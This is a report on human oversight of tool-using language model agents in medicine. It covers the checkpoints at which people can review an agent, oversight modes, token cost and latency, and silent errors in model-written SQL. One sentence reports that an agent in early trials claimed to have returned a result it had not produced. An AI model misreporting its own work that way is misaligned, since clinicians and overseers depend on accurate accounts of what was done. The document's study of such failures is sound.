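# Human oversight of tool-using language model agents in high-stakes professional work

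## How a tool-using model works and where people check it

Human oversight of language model agents means checking and correcting what the software produces, and stopping it when necessary. Besides writing text, the software can query a patient database, search the medical or legal literature, run a calculation and prepare an order for a doctor to sign. The practice is still new in medicine. Ardic (2026) reviewed agents for clinical use and found that the evidence consists largely of technical tests, prototypes and conceptual papers, with few prospective studies in routine care.

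A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can predict what is likely to come next, and it then produces an answer one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token averages about three quarters of a word in English. Providers commonly charge by the token, including tokens that some models generate on the way to an answer and that the user never sees. A model on its own has no patient records, so if someone asks it how many patients at a practice take a certain drug, it should decline but may produce a plausible number instead.

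### Tool calls, agents and fixed pipelines

Tools are outside software, such as databases, search engines and calculators, that give a model information or abilities it lacks. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange in five steps. An application sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it, such as a search term. The application runs the tool. It then sends the output back to the model along with the earlier text, and the model either writes its answer or makes another call. Because the model can reach a tool only through the application, the organisation that runs the application can log a call, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves it.

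Suppose a pharmacist at a group of general practices asks how many patients with type 2 diabetes take semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. A developer could handle such questions with a fixed pipeline, whose steps always run in the same order. The model picks out the medical terms, ordinary software looks up their codes, the model fills in a query, the database runs it, and the model puts the number into a sentence. If the pharmacist types "Ozempic", a brand name for semaglutide, and the lookup finds nothing, the pipeline cannot go back and try another term. It either stops or continues with an empty list. An agent could try the lookup again with "semaglutide".

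Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow paths that a developer coded in advance, and agents, which direct their own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

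Other writers use "agent" more loosely. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features, including memory kept across steps and a division of labour between modules, which would include some pipelines. The narrower definition is more useful for oversight because a reviewer can inspect a pipeline's steps once, before it is used with the first patient, while an agent's steps differ from request to request and nobody can be sure of them until the agent has taken them. This flexibility also makes agents slower and more expensive, and Anthropic warns that their errors can compound from one step to the next.

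### One request, step by step

The pharmacist's question is close to a real one. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an agent that writes database queries for National Health Service staff, in which a pharmacist asked for the "number of patients on semaglutide" to check spending.

The agent first has to settle what the question means. "Take" probably means a current prescription, and the pharmacist wants only people with type 2 diabetes. The agent then has to find the right codes. A health record database stores diagnoses as standard codes, with separate ones for type 2 diabetes itself, a history of it, and the uncontrolled form. The code list that Boyle and colleagues give for type 2 diabetes has 163 entries. Their list for semaglutide has 12, covering different products and strengths, and comes with a rule that the prescription must fall within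 the last three months. Finding the right list takes some searching, since the word "diabetes" alone brings up 407 candidates in that service's library.

With both lists, the agent can write a query that finds every patient with at least one code from the diabetes list and at least one semaglutide prescription from the past three months, and counts each patient once. The application runs the query. In the Nottinghamshire system, the result goes to the user's screen and the model never receives patient data, but a developer can also let the result return to the model as text. If it does, and the count is 240, the agent writes that 240 patients with type 2 diabetes take semaglutide. It might then propose an action, such as sending those patients letters inviting them to a medication review.

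### Five points at which a person can check

A person can check the model's interpretation of the request, its query, the data returned, its answer and its action. A small request can go wrong at any of these steps.

Interpretation is easy to overlook because the agent may decide what a question means without saying so. Semaglutide is sold as several products. *AskGLP1* (2026), a study of patients' online accounts of this family of drugs, lists Ozempic, Wegovy and Rybelsus. Doctors prescribe Wegovy mainly for weight loss, so a diabetic patient who takes it to lose weight may not belong in the count if the pharmacist is planning the budget for diabetes treatment, but does belong if the pharmacist is worried about side effects. Boyle and colleagues report a plainer failure, in which a pharmacist asked how many patients were prescribed PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy) and the agent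 counted patients on pertuzumab, a cancer drug. The person who asked is best placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know what the question was for.

The agent can interpret the request correctly and still write the wrong query. It might leave out the codes for the tablet form, which lowers the count from 240 to 205. It might drop the three-month rule, which raises the count to 310 by including people who stopped treatment last year. Or it might count prescriptions instead of patients, so that someone who collected the drug three times is counted three times. These are silent errors, because the query runs without an error message and returns a believable number. To find them, someone has to read the query and its code lists, or compare the count with a figure from another source.

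Sometimes a sound query returns faulty data. A patient who buys Wegovy from a private clinic may have no prescription in the practice's record. One practice's records may have failed to load overnight. The software may pass only the first 100 rows to the agent, which then treats them as the full result. Reading the query more closely reveals none of these problems, so the checker has to find out when the last update ran, count the practices that appear, and open a few records by hand to see whether they fit the description.

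The agent puts the result into its own words, and its answer can misstate that result. The database records prescriptions, not whether patients took the drug, so "240 patients take semaglutide" already claims slightly more than the data support. A worse answer would give 240 as the number of all patients on the drug, with or without diabetes, or would omit the three-month rule, which could lead a colleague to compare the figure with an annual one. In early tests of Boyle and colleagues' system, the agent occasionally claimed to have returned a result when it had only assembled the group of patients.

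The action needs its own check even when the answer is right. An agent might correctly count 240 patients and propose moving them all to a cheaper drug, which would be unsafe for any patient who has reacted badly to that drug before. The tool call that carries out the action can also be wrong. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that plan correctly but then issue the wrong tool call or give it malformed values.

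An error in one step also affects the steps after it. If the query leaves out the codes for tablets, the count comes out at 205, the answer repeats it, and 35 patients receive no letter. A person who checks only the letters will find all 205 correctly addressed, so approving the last step is a poor substitute for checking the query. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue more broadly that evaluation has to cover the reliability of the whole system, because the model's performance is only one part of it.

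### Four kinds of oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight during live operation as the most consequential, because the person can still intervene before an output takes effect.

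With prior approval, the system does not act until someone agrees. Expert review is a form of prior approval in which a qualified person checks a query, answer or proposed action before anyone uses it. The pharmacist might approve the query before it runs, or the letters before they go out. Approval can cover single actions or a whole plan. Anthropic added a plan-approval mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, after finding that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests.

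With review afterwards, the action goes ahead and a person examines the result later. For example, the letters go out on Monday and the pharmacist reads the list on Tuesday. This is adequate for a wrong clinic time, which a second letter can correct, but it cannot undo a wrong dose that a patient has already injected.

An audit examines only a sample of finished cases. It is meant to estimate how often the system errs and to improve later work, and it does little for a patient whose case falls outside the sample. A small audit can also miss every error. If 20 of a month's 1,000 answers are wrong and an auditor draws 50 at random, the chance that the sample contains no wrong answers is about 35%.

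Monitoring with power to stop means that a person watches the system run and can halt it. The EU AI Act, as quoted in a Council of Europe document, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output and interrupt it through a "stop" button or something similar. Experienced users of coding agents seem to move towards this kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. The pattern may not carry over to the pharmacist. A programmer can often run the code and see it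 fail, but a pharmacist watching the system would have no reason to stop it if it miscounted patients without showing an error.

Most organisations will need a mixture of oversight methods. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a range from a person approving every action to a person only observing, with audits afterwards. It describes continuous oversight of every workflow as impractical at scale, and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. However, the EDPS warns that a human presence alone is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, for instance where the person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to overrule the system.

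### What makes the work high-stakes

In this report, work is high-stakes when a mistake can do serious or hard-to-reverse harm and a professional is responsible for the result. Whether the pharmacist's count qualifies depends on how it is used. In a rough spending estimate, an error of 35 patients does little harm and can be corrected next month. If the practices use the same list to decide whose treatment changes, the error can affect patients' health, and a later correction may not undo the harm.

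Irreversible actions appear to be rare in general use. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible and 73% as having some form of human involvement. However, Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and almost half were for software engineering, so these figures are a weak guide to how agents are used in a clinic or a law firm.

Professionals remain responsible for work that software drafts. A doctor answers for a prescription and a lawyer for a court filing. Several proposals for medicine therefore require a person to make or approve certain decisions. *From chat to act*, an article on agents in rheumatology, recommends that each clinical workflow specify which actions an agent may take alone and which, such as medication orders, need human approval. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* would have nurses make a first check of a model's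 output but reserves diagnoses, medication changes and executable orders for an authorised clinician. EDPS (2026) states a general rule of proportionality, under which high-risk processing calls for more formal and robust oversight and lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight.

Ye and colleagues sort medical systems into four levels by what the systems are allowed to do. Each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it.

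| Level | What the system may do | The same level in the semaglutide case |
|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain, without personal advice | Explain what semaglutide is |
| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract, structure and combine information | Count the diabetic patients with a current prescription |
| L2, decision support | Recommend, without acting | Advise whether a particular patient should stay on the drug |
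| L3, supervised agent | Plan, call tools and queue actions for sign-off | Draft a changed prescription and hold it for a clinician's signature |

The pharmacist's agent does not fit neatly into one level of this scale. It produces a count, which belongs at L1, but it chooses its own steps and calls tools, which Ye and colleagues reserve for L3. IMDA avoids this problem by rating the range of actions open to an agent separately from its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. An agent that can only read the database can have a lot of freedom and still be unable to alter any records. It can cause harm mostly by producing a wrong number that a person then acts on.

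## What tool calls add in cost and waiting time

The agent that counts patients on semaglutide might finish in three steps if it finds both code lists at once, or need fifteen if its first searches bring up the wrong candidates. A step is one request to the model, which ends in tool calls or an answer. With typical amounts of text, the model reads about thirteen times as much in the longer run, although there are only five times as many steps.

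### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

A language model keeps nothing in memory between requests, so at every step the application resends the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question, and every earlier call and result. The provider charges for all of this text each time.

Suppose that the fixed instructions take up S tokens and that each step adds r tokens, made up of the model's call and the tool's reply. The model reads S tokens at the first step, S + r at the second, S + 2r at the third, and S + (n − 1)r at step n. Over n steps the total input is

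nS + r·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. The part that comes from the instructions grows in line with the number of steps, while the part that comes from the history grows roughly with its square.

If the instructions take up 4,000 tokens (S) and each step adds 1,500 to the history (r), the model reads 16,500 tokens over three steps and 217,500 over fifteen. It reads 25,000 in the fifteenth step alone, more than in the entire three-step run. In runs of seven steps or more, the accumulated history accounts for more of the tokens read than the repeated instructions do.

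The size of the tool's replies matters as much as the number of steps. If the database returned long tables, so that each step added 6,000 tokens instead of 1,500, the model would read 690,000 tokens over the fifteen-step run. Developers therefore have good reason to shorten replies, despite the risk of truncated results.

### Waiting for the model, the tools and people

Waiting time is a plain sum. If the model takes m seconds at a given step and the tool takes t seconds, and people take h seconds in all to answer questions and give approvals, then

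latency = (m₁ + t₁) + (m₂ + t₂) + … + (mₙ + tₙ) + h.

The model's share of the waiting time depends more on how much it writes than on how much it reads, because it can process its input in parallel but must write its reply one token at a time. A long history therefore increases cost more than waiting time. Hidden reasoning before an answer increases both.

If each of the fifteen steps takes four seconds of model time and one second of tool time, the agent finishes in 75 seconds. If a colleague must also approve the query before it runs, and takes 20 minutes to get to it and five to read it, the pharmacist waits a little over 26 minutes. The approval accounts for 95% of that time, and a model twice as fast would save 30 seconds.

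### What caching, parallel calls and delegation save

Caching lowers the price of rereading. The provider stores the calculations the model has already done on the opening part of a text, and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For its cost estimates, *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, at $5 per million tokens of new input and $0.50 per million tokens of cached input. At those prices, if every token the model has read before comes from the cache, the semaglutide example works out as follows.

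| Steps | Tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,500 | $0.08 | $0.04 |
| 7 | 59,500 | $0.30 | $0.09 |
| 15 | 217,500 | $1.09 | $0.22 |
| 30 | 772,500 | $3.86 | $0.60 |

Caching saves money only if the start of the text stays the same. If the application puts the current time in the first line, or deletes an old result to save space, the provider charges full price for everything after the change. Caching also doesn't reduce the price of output. GPT-5.5's output costs $30 per million tokens, so writing 300 tokens at each of fifteen steps adds about 14 cents to the 22 cents for cached input.

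Parallel calls save both time and tokens. An agent can look up the codes for diabetes and for semaglutide in the same step, because neither search depends on the other, so the wait is only as long as the slower search. The agent also rereads earlier material fewer times. If it could fetch the same material in five steps, with three calls at each, every step would add 4,500 tokens and the total would fall from 217,500 to 65,000. But some steps must still happen in order, because the agent cannot write its query until it has the code lists.

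Delegation divides the history among separate runs. A main agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, a separate model run with its own short history, and gets back only a summary. Three sub-agents that take five steps each would read 35,000 tokens apiece, or 105,000 altogether. A main agent that takes four steps and adds 500 tokens at each would read another 19,000. The total of 124,000 is a little over half of what one long run would read. Delegation is wasteful for a short job because every sub-agent needs its own copy of the instructions. Splitting the three-step run among three sub-agents would raise the total from 16,500 tokens to 31,000.

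Delegation makes omissions harder to find. If a sub-agent compiles a list of semaglutide codes but leaves out the tablets, the main agent's history won't show the omission. A reviewer would need the sub-agent's log to find it.

### What the extra steps bought in simulated consultations

Whether the added cost is worthwhile depends on how much more accurate the answers become. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, February 2026) measured both cost and accuracy. In the main test, a model played a doctor who questioned a simulated patient, asked for test results and had up to 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. The 214 cases came from medical board examination questions. The researchers ran Meta's Llama-4 on its own and then as the underlying model for OpenManus, an open-source agent that can browse the web, run code and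 edit files. Keeping the model the same let them isolate the effect of the agent design.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| OpenManus as supplied | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| OpenManus told to act as a physician's assistant | 56.5% | 142,316 | 54.6 |
| The same, with encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 |

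Between the top and bottom rows, token use rose almost twelvefold and waiting time about doubled. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but with 214 cases the study could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. If the gain is real, the agent used about 1.7 million extra tokens for each additional correct diagnosis. The agent as supplied used six times as many tokens as the plain model and did slightly worse. On 200 further cases from hospital records, the two customised versions reached about 28% accuracy, again without a significant gain.

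The agent OpenManus answered 30.3% of 862 hard multiple-choice questions correctly, significantly more than Llama-4's 23.2%, but it used 29,150 tokens per question where Llama-4 used 276. GPT-4.1 on its own scored 28.8%, not significantly different from the agent, with 274 tokens per question. Switching from Llama-4 to GPT-4.1 therefore gave nearly the same accuracy as using the agent, with about a hundredth of the tokens.

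Llama-4 and GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and are now several generations old, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents. The token figures will probably become outdated more slowly, because an agent built on a newer model still has to reread its history, though it may need fewer steps if it searches better.

### Why other studies find much larger gains

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2025) reached a far more favourable conclusion in *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*. They reviewed 20 peer-reviewed studies that compared agents with plain models on clinical tasks, and the agents were more accurate in every study. The gains ranged from small to more than 60 percentage points, with a median of 53 points in the studies where a single agent called tools.

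The choice of task explains much of the difference. The review found agents particularly effective at well-defined jobs such as working out a dose or retrieving evidence. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a narrative review, describes Goodell and colleagues' test of agents on one such job, clinical calculation. Purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents using LLaMA models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents using GPT models. A calculator provides the correct formula and exact arithmetic, which the model could not reliably supply itself. In Liu and colleagues' consultations, the simulated patient had the most useful information, and the plain model could question the patient as well as the agent could. A web search could add only general medical knowledge, much of which the model had already learned in training.

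The possible improvement also depends on the model's baseline. A model that gets 88% of its calculations wrong can improve by at most 88 percentage points. Llama-4 started at 51.4%, so even an agent with a perfect score could not have improved on it by 53 points.

There are also reasons to treat the median with care. It covers only some of the 20 studies, and researchers may be more willing to publish an agent that works than one that fails. Several of the studies used synthetic data. Gorenshtein and colleagues judged the outcomes too varied to pool in a meta-analysis. Their search ended in August 2025, six months before Liu and colleagues published.

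The pharmacist's question is closer to the calculation studies than to the consultations. Without access to the database, a model can only guess at the count, so the first few tool calls are worth almost any expense or delay. It is harder to decide whether the job needs an agent or a fixed pipeline would do. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* suggests three conditions that justify an agent: the evidence has to come from several different sources, the next step has to depend on an earlier result, and the output should include evidence that a person can inspect. Counting patients on a drug hardly meets the second condition when the code list is well maintained, but it does when the agent has to search hundreds of candidate codes and try again after a poor result.

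### One agent or many when requests pile up

When a service receives many requests at once, how it divides them can matter more than which model it uses. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave four models batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 small jobs. Each job was to find a research abstract, extract a field from a discharge note or calculate a dose, and software marked an answer as right only if it matched the expected text. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or a controller called an orchestrator sent each job to a separate worker with one tool.

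Accuracy across the four models fell from 90.6% at five jobs to 65.3% at eighty with the orchestrator, and from 73.1% to 16.6% with the single agent. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the four, stayed above 91% with the orchestrator but dropped from 96% to 33.9% with the single agent. The researchers suggest that each worker does better because it sees only the text its own job requires.

The token counts follow the pattern in the formula. When the number of jobs rose sixteenfold, from 5 to 80, GPT-4.1-mini's token use rose about sixteenfold with the orchestrator, from 3,700 to 60,000, and about 156-fold with the single agent, from 25,000 to 3.9 million. If token use had grown with the square of the number of jobs, it would have risen 256-fold.

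With five jobs, the single agent was about three times as fast as the orchestrated team, but with eighty it took nearly three times as long. The paper gives these times in seconds, but milliseconds seem more likely, because in seconds the single agent would have spent more than four days on eighty small jobs. The ratios are the same either way.

These results do not show that a service needs an elaborate team of agents. Few people would paste 80 unrelated requests into one conversation, and an application that started a fresh conversation for each request would probably get most of the same benefit. Each worker also had only one job and one tool, which made it more like a fixed pipeline than an agent. With a single agent, two of the four models often failed to return a usable answer for large batches, so their token and time figures are hard to compare.

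The evidence for dividing work among several agents is weaker when there is only one case to handle. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 multi-agent systems with 8 single agents on 1,190 real cases of abdominal pain, using models that are now old. The multi-agent systems did better on computing cost in 77% of pairwise comparisons but on diagnostic accuracy in only 53%, which is close to chance. A team built from the best model for each part of the job diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, while one of the less carefully selected teams diagnosed 77.4% correctly. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports that a single agent needed less computation in a simulated decision task for a Mars rover. A developer would have to measure both arrangements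 on the actual workload.

### Stronger models and more reasoning

The same tool can improve one model's performance and worsen another's. Almeida and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on 72 real breast cancer cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. Each system read a case summary and recommended treatment. The simplest system was a model with no tools. Others could search the web or PubMed, an index of medical research, and the most elaborate created its own sub-agents and passed their work to a fact-checking agent. A grading model then scored each recommendation from 0 to 1 using criteria, 1,147 in total, that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written with access to the oncologists' decisions.

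Adding up the paper's category scores gives GPT-5.5 about 0.53 with no tools, 0.57 with web search and 0.58 with its own team of sub-agents, so web search alone accounted for most of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, fell from about 0.40 with no tools to 0.36 when it could search PubMed. Almeida and colleagues suggest that weaker models are worse at judging when to search, which sources to trust and how to apply them to the patient. The differences are small for 72 cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the criteria, was also one of the models tested.

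*Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* reports the largest gains in small and medium-sized models, which appears to contradict this. But its best results came when the researchers put clinical guidelines into the prompts, so the models did not have to find and judge sources themselves. Weaker models may benefit from having a task divided up for them and still do badly when they have to search on their own.

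Users can also pay for more reasoning. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text they generate before they answer. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models as doctors in simulated online consultations. The models could open patient documents, order tests, prescribe, refer and write the final note. To pass, a model had to make sound clinical decisions, communicate well and use its tools correctly in the same consultation. The highest pass rate in the main comparison was 23.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra.

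More effort did not reliably raise that rate. Over three repeated trials, GPT-6-Astra passed 21.1% of text-only cases at its high setting and 20.4% at its maximum, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 17.5% to 21.1%. Claude's pass rate for tool use rose from 54.9% to 67.6%, but its pass rate for clinical decisions fell from 37.4% to 33.4%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra effort can add cost without making the whole consultation more reliable, and they recommend choosing the setting for each model and budget. A hospital might not want to pay for a setting that fills in forms more accurately but worsens clinical judgement, even if the total score goes up.

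### Falling prices and the cost of people's time

The price of a given level of model performance has been falling fast, but estimates of the rate vary widely with the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that estimated a 10-fold to 1,000-fold fall per year, and another that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

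These estimates describe the price of a fixed level of performance, but users often move to a newer model instead of paying less for the old level. Almeida and colleagues list a price of $0.30 per million new input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $1.50 for its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. An organisation that always buys the latest model and lets it take more steps may not see its bill fall.

Even so, the model is already a small part of the cost of careful work. An oncologist took 15 hours and 45 minutes to check ten of the breast cancer recommendations claim by claim, or about 1 hour and 35 minutes per case. Individual reviews took from 45 minutes to two and a half hours. The oncologist found 75 errors, including 15 incorrect recommendations and 12 missing ones. This was a research exercise, and a doctor in a clinic would check less thoroughly. But a million tokens of new input to GPT-5.5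 cost $5, far less than an hour and a half of a specialist's time.

A tenfold fall in price would reduce the input cost of the fifteen-step semaglutide run from $1.09 to about 11 cents, but the time needed to check its query would stay the same. Waiting time would not necessarily fall either, because steps that depend on one another still have to run in order, the database takes as long as before, and approval requests still have to wait for someone to review them.

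Cheaper models can increase the human share of the cost if they produce more text to check. In Zhu and colleagues' consultations, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash wrote about 19,100 characters to the patient in each case, while GPT-6-Astra wrote about 7,500. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash had a higher pass rate for clinical decisions, 43.1% against 30.2%, but it made a moderately misleading or potentially harmful medical statement in more than half of cases, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6-Astra. A reviewer would have had to find those statements in two and a half times as much text.

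## How database queries written by a model go wrong

Most health record databases take queries in SQL, a standard language in which a few lines specify which rows to keep, how to combine tables and what to count. Current models write valid SQL with little trouble, but they have more difficulty making it match what the person asking meant. A wrong query usually returns a number just as fast as a right one and uses as much computing power.

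### Why the model writes a query at all

An application could skip SQL and paste the records directly into the model's input. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and records of emergency department visits at a New York hospital group. The models had to count the rows that met one condition, or several conditions with exclusions, in tables of only 5 to 25 rows. On the harder task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time when it answered immediately and 77.4% when the researchers told it to reason step by step. Even with this reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on larger ones.

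The researchers then had the models write Python code for the harder task, and ran the code themselves. GPT-4o and two Qwen models came close to a perfect score, although each model had only 50 attempts. Other models often returned their code in a format that the application could not read, a failure that is at least obvious because no number comes back. The code was unreadable in 34% to 50% of attempts for three DeepSeek models and in 98% for Llama-3.3-70B, which had been the best at the same task when it reasoned step by step.

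These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably count 25 rows more reliably. But a hospital database can hold hundreds of millions of rows, far too many for a model to read, so models still need code to count them. Code makes the count exact, but the model can still count the wrong thing. These tasks hardly tested for that error because they stated their conditions outright.

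### From question to SQL

Before writing SQL, a model must decide whom to count, over what period and, for a rate, which group to divide by. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents mistakes at this step by agents working on the records of 365,000 patients at a Boston hospital. One agent was asked about patients whose first hospital stay included a particular bowel diagnosis and a kidney test, and had to count how many of them had a microbiology test during their second stay. It started from the first stay that met both conditions, even if the patient had been in hospital before, and answered 771 instead of 250. In another case, an agent took "a subsequent hospital admission" to mean one within 30 days, though the question set no such limit. It found 3 patients instead of 14, and its list of the most common insurers left out Medicare, which should have tied for first.

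Ordinary words can also lead a model to write the wrong query. In *M3*, Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude for the number of current patients aged 60 or over. Claude treated everyone without a date of death as current and returned 44, but only one of those patients was still in hospital.

People make these mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined queries that human experts had written as reference answers for tests. Some left out everything after midnight at the start of the last day of the period they were meant to cover. Others calculated age by subtracting the birth year from the current year, which gives an age one year too high for anyone who hasn't had their birthday yet that year.

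Many questions leave these choices open. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, gave health professionals an agent that could ask what they meant. It asked after 24.8% of the questions they composed freely, but after only 1.8% of the fully specified questions written by the researchers. The most common reason for asking, in 36% of these exchanges, was doubt about which patients to include. Tests that use only fully specified questions therefore miss much of the difficulty.

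Once the population is clear, the model has to choose which diagnosis codes to search for. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases in 2015, so older and newer records use different codes for the same illness. One of Qiao and colleagues' agents had to find out how patients with ileus, a stalled bowel, had come into hospital. It looked up the codes, found those from the ninth edition, and then wrote a query that used only the tenth. The query's results listed transfers from other hospitals first, although most of the patients had come through the emergency room. Punctuation can also cause errors. This database stores the code 250.00 as 25000, so a query that includes the dot finds nothing.

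A code list can also be too broad. Qiao and colleagues asked about patients with one specific asthma code who later had a certain hormone test and a prescription for acetaminophen. The agent counted 33 patients instead of 15 because it accepted the whole family of asthma codes and any drug name containing "acetaminophen". This kind of mistake is hard to recognise because a doctor might well prefer the wider definition for some purposes. Other matches are plainly wrong. In Lee, Yoo and colleagues' study, a search for "epinephrine" also picked up norepinephrine, a different drug whose name contains the search term.

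Local record-keeping conventions also cause errors. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tested agents on 47 questions about a real hospital database whose conventions nobody had fully documented. For example, "eosinophil", a type of white blood cell, could refer to either of two laboratory measurements, which peaked on different dates. A plain agent built on GPT-5.4-mini answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, with about six calls to the model per question. A method that checked its guesses against the data before settling on them reached 55.2%, but needed 36 calls per question.

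The model then has to join the tables by matching rows that share a value, such as a patient number. If the matching rule is too strict, valid records disappear. One agent in the study by Lee, Yoo and colleagues matched medication orders to administered doses only when their times were identical, and lost the vast majority of valid pairs. If one row matches several others, the join repeats it, and a later count or average may include the same patient many times.

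When the database finally runs the query, it rejects mistakes such as a misspelled column name or a missing bracket, and an agent can usually fix these from the error message. But a query that selects the wrong population can still run without an error message. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving model-written queries, points out that finding such silent errors requires a known correct answer or a person's judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations into Executable EHR*, every query ran after minor fixes, but ratings for code lists, time limits and logic fell sharply when the models had only a diagram of the patient definition to work from.

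### A silent error in seven rows

Even a query on a very small table can contain a silent error. Suppose a hospital manager asks how many patients came in with heart failure between January and March, and the admissions table, invented for this example, looks like this.

| Admission | Patient | Age | Diagnosis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | 82 | Heart failure | 3 January |
| 102 | B | 64 | Heart failure | 9 January |
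| 103 | A | 82 | Heart failure | 2 February |
| 104 | C | 71 | Pneumonia | 11 February |
| 105 | D | 58 | Heart failure | 20 February |
| 106 | A | 82 | Heart failure | 15 March |
| 107 | B | 64 | Heart failure | 28 March |

The model might write this query:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions WHERE diagnosis = 'Heart failure'`

The database counts the matching rows and returns 6. But patient A appears three times and patient B twice, so only three people came in with heart failure. The correct query replaces `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT patient)`, which counts each patient once. The mistake is easy to see in seven rows, but in a large hospital the same query might return 3,000 instead of 1,500, and few managers would know which number to expect.

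The error also affects averages. The three patients have a mean age of 68, but the mean over the six admissions is 72, because the oldest patient was admitted most often. Suppose the model also joins a table of blood tests, with four tests for admission 101, two each for 102 and 103, and one each for the other three. The heart failure admissions now fill 11 rows, with a mean age of about 75. `COUNT(DISTINCT patient)` would still return 3, so a reviewer who checked only the count could miss the wrong average.

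The right way to count depends on the question. If the manager wants to know how many beds to staff, six admissions is the useful figure. Lee, Yoo and colleagues found mistakes in both directions, including agents that removed repeated records when the user wanted to count events.

One of Qiao and colleagues' agents made the same mistake on real records. It had to name the five diagnoses that the most patients had alongside a certain laboratory test. It counted every combination of test and diagnosis, so a patient who had the test 20 times was counted 20 times for each diagnosis. Three of the five diagnoses it named were wrong, including acute respiratory failure, which probably made the list because patients that ill have many tests.

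Models make many more mistakes when counting across a population than when answering questions about one patient. GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting answered 85% of single-patient questions correctly but only 45% of population questions, when Qiao and colleagues' scores are averaged over six types of question. A mistake in how the query handles each patient can change who is counted. The test questions were deliberately intricate, and newer models may do better, but the pharmacist's semaglutide question is also a population question.

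The most common type of error varies by model. Among the failures that Qiao and colleagues classified, Kimi-K2.5 most often misunderstood the question (38%), while the older GPT-4.1 most often got the SQL logic wrong (41%). Errors in looking up medical codes came second for both, at 29% and 32%. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a smaller set of queries by GPT-5-mini and attributed 54% of the errors to defining the patient group and its codes, compared with 14% for totals and rates. Models did much of the error classification in both studies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, someone who can check only one part of a query would do well to choose the patient group and its code list.

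### ASCENT and the EpiTrap questions

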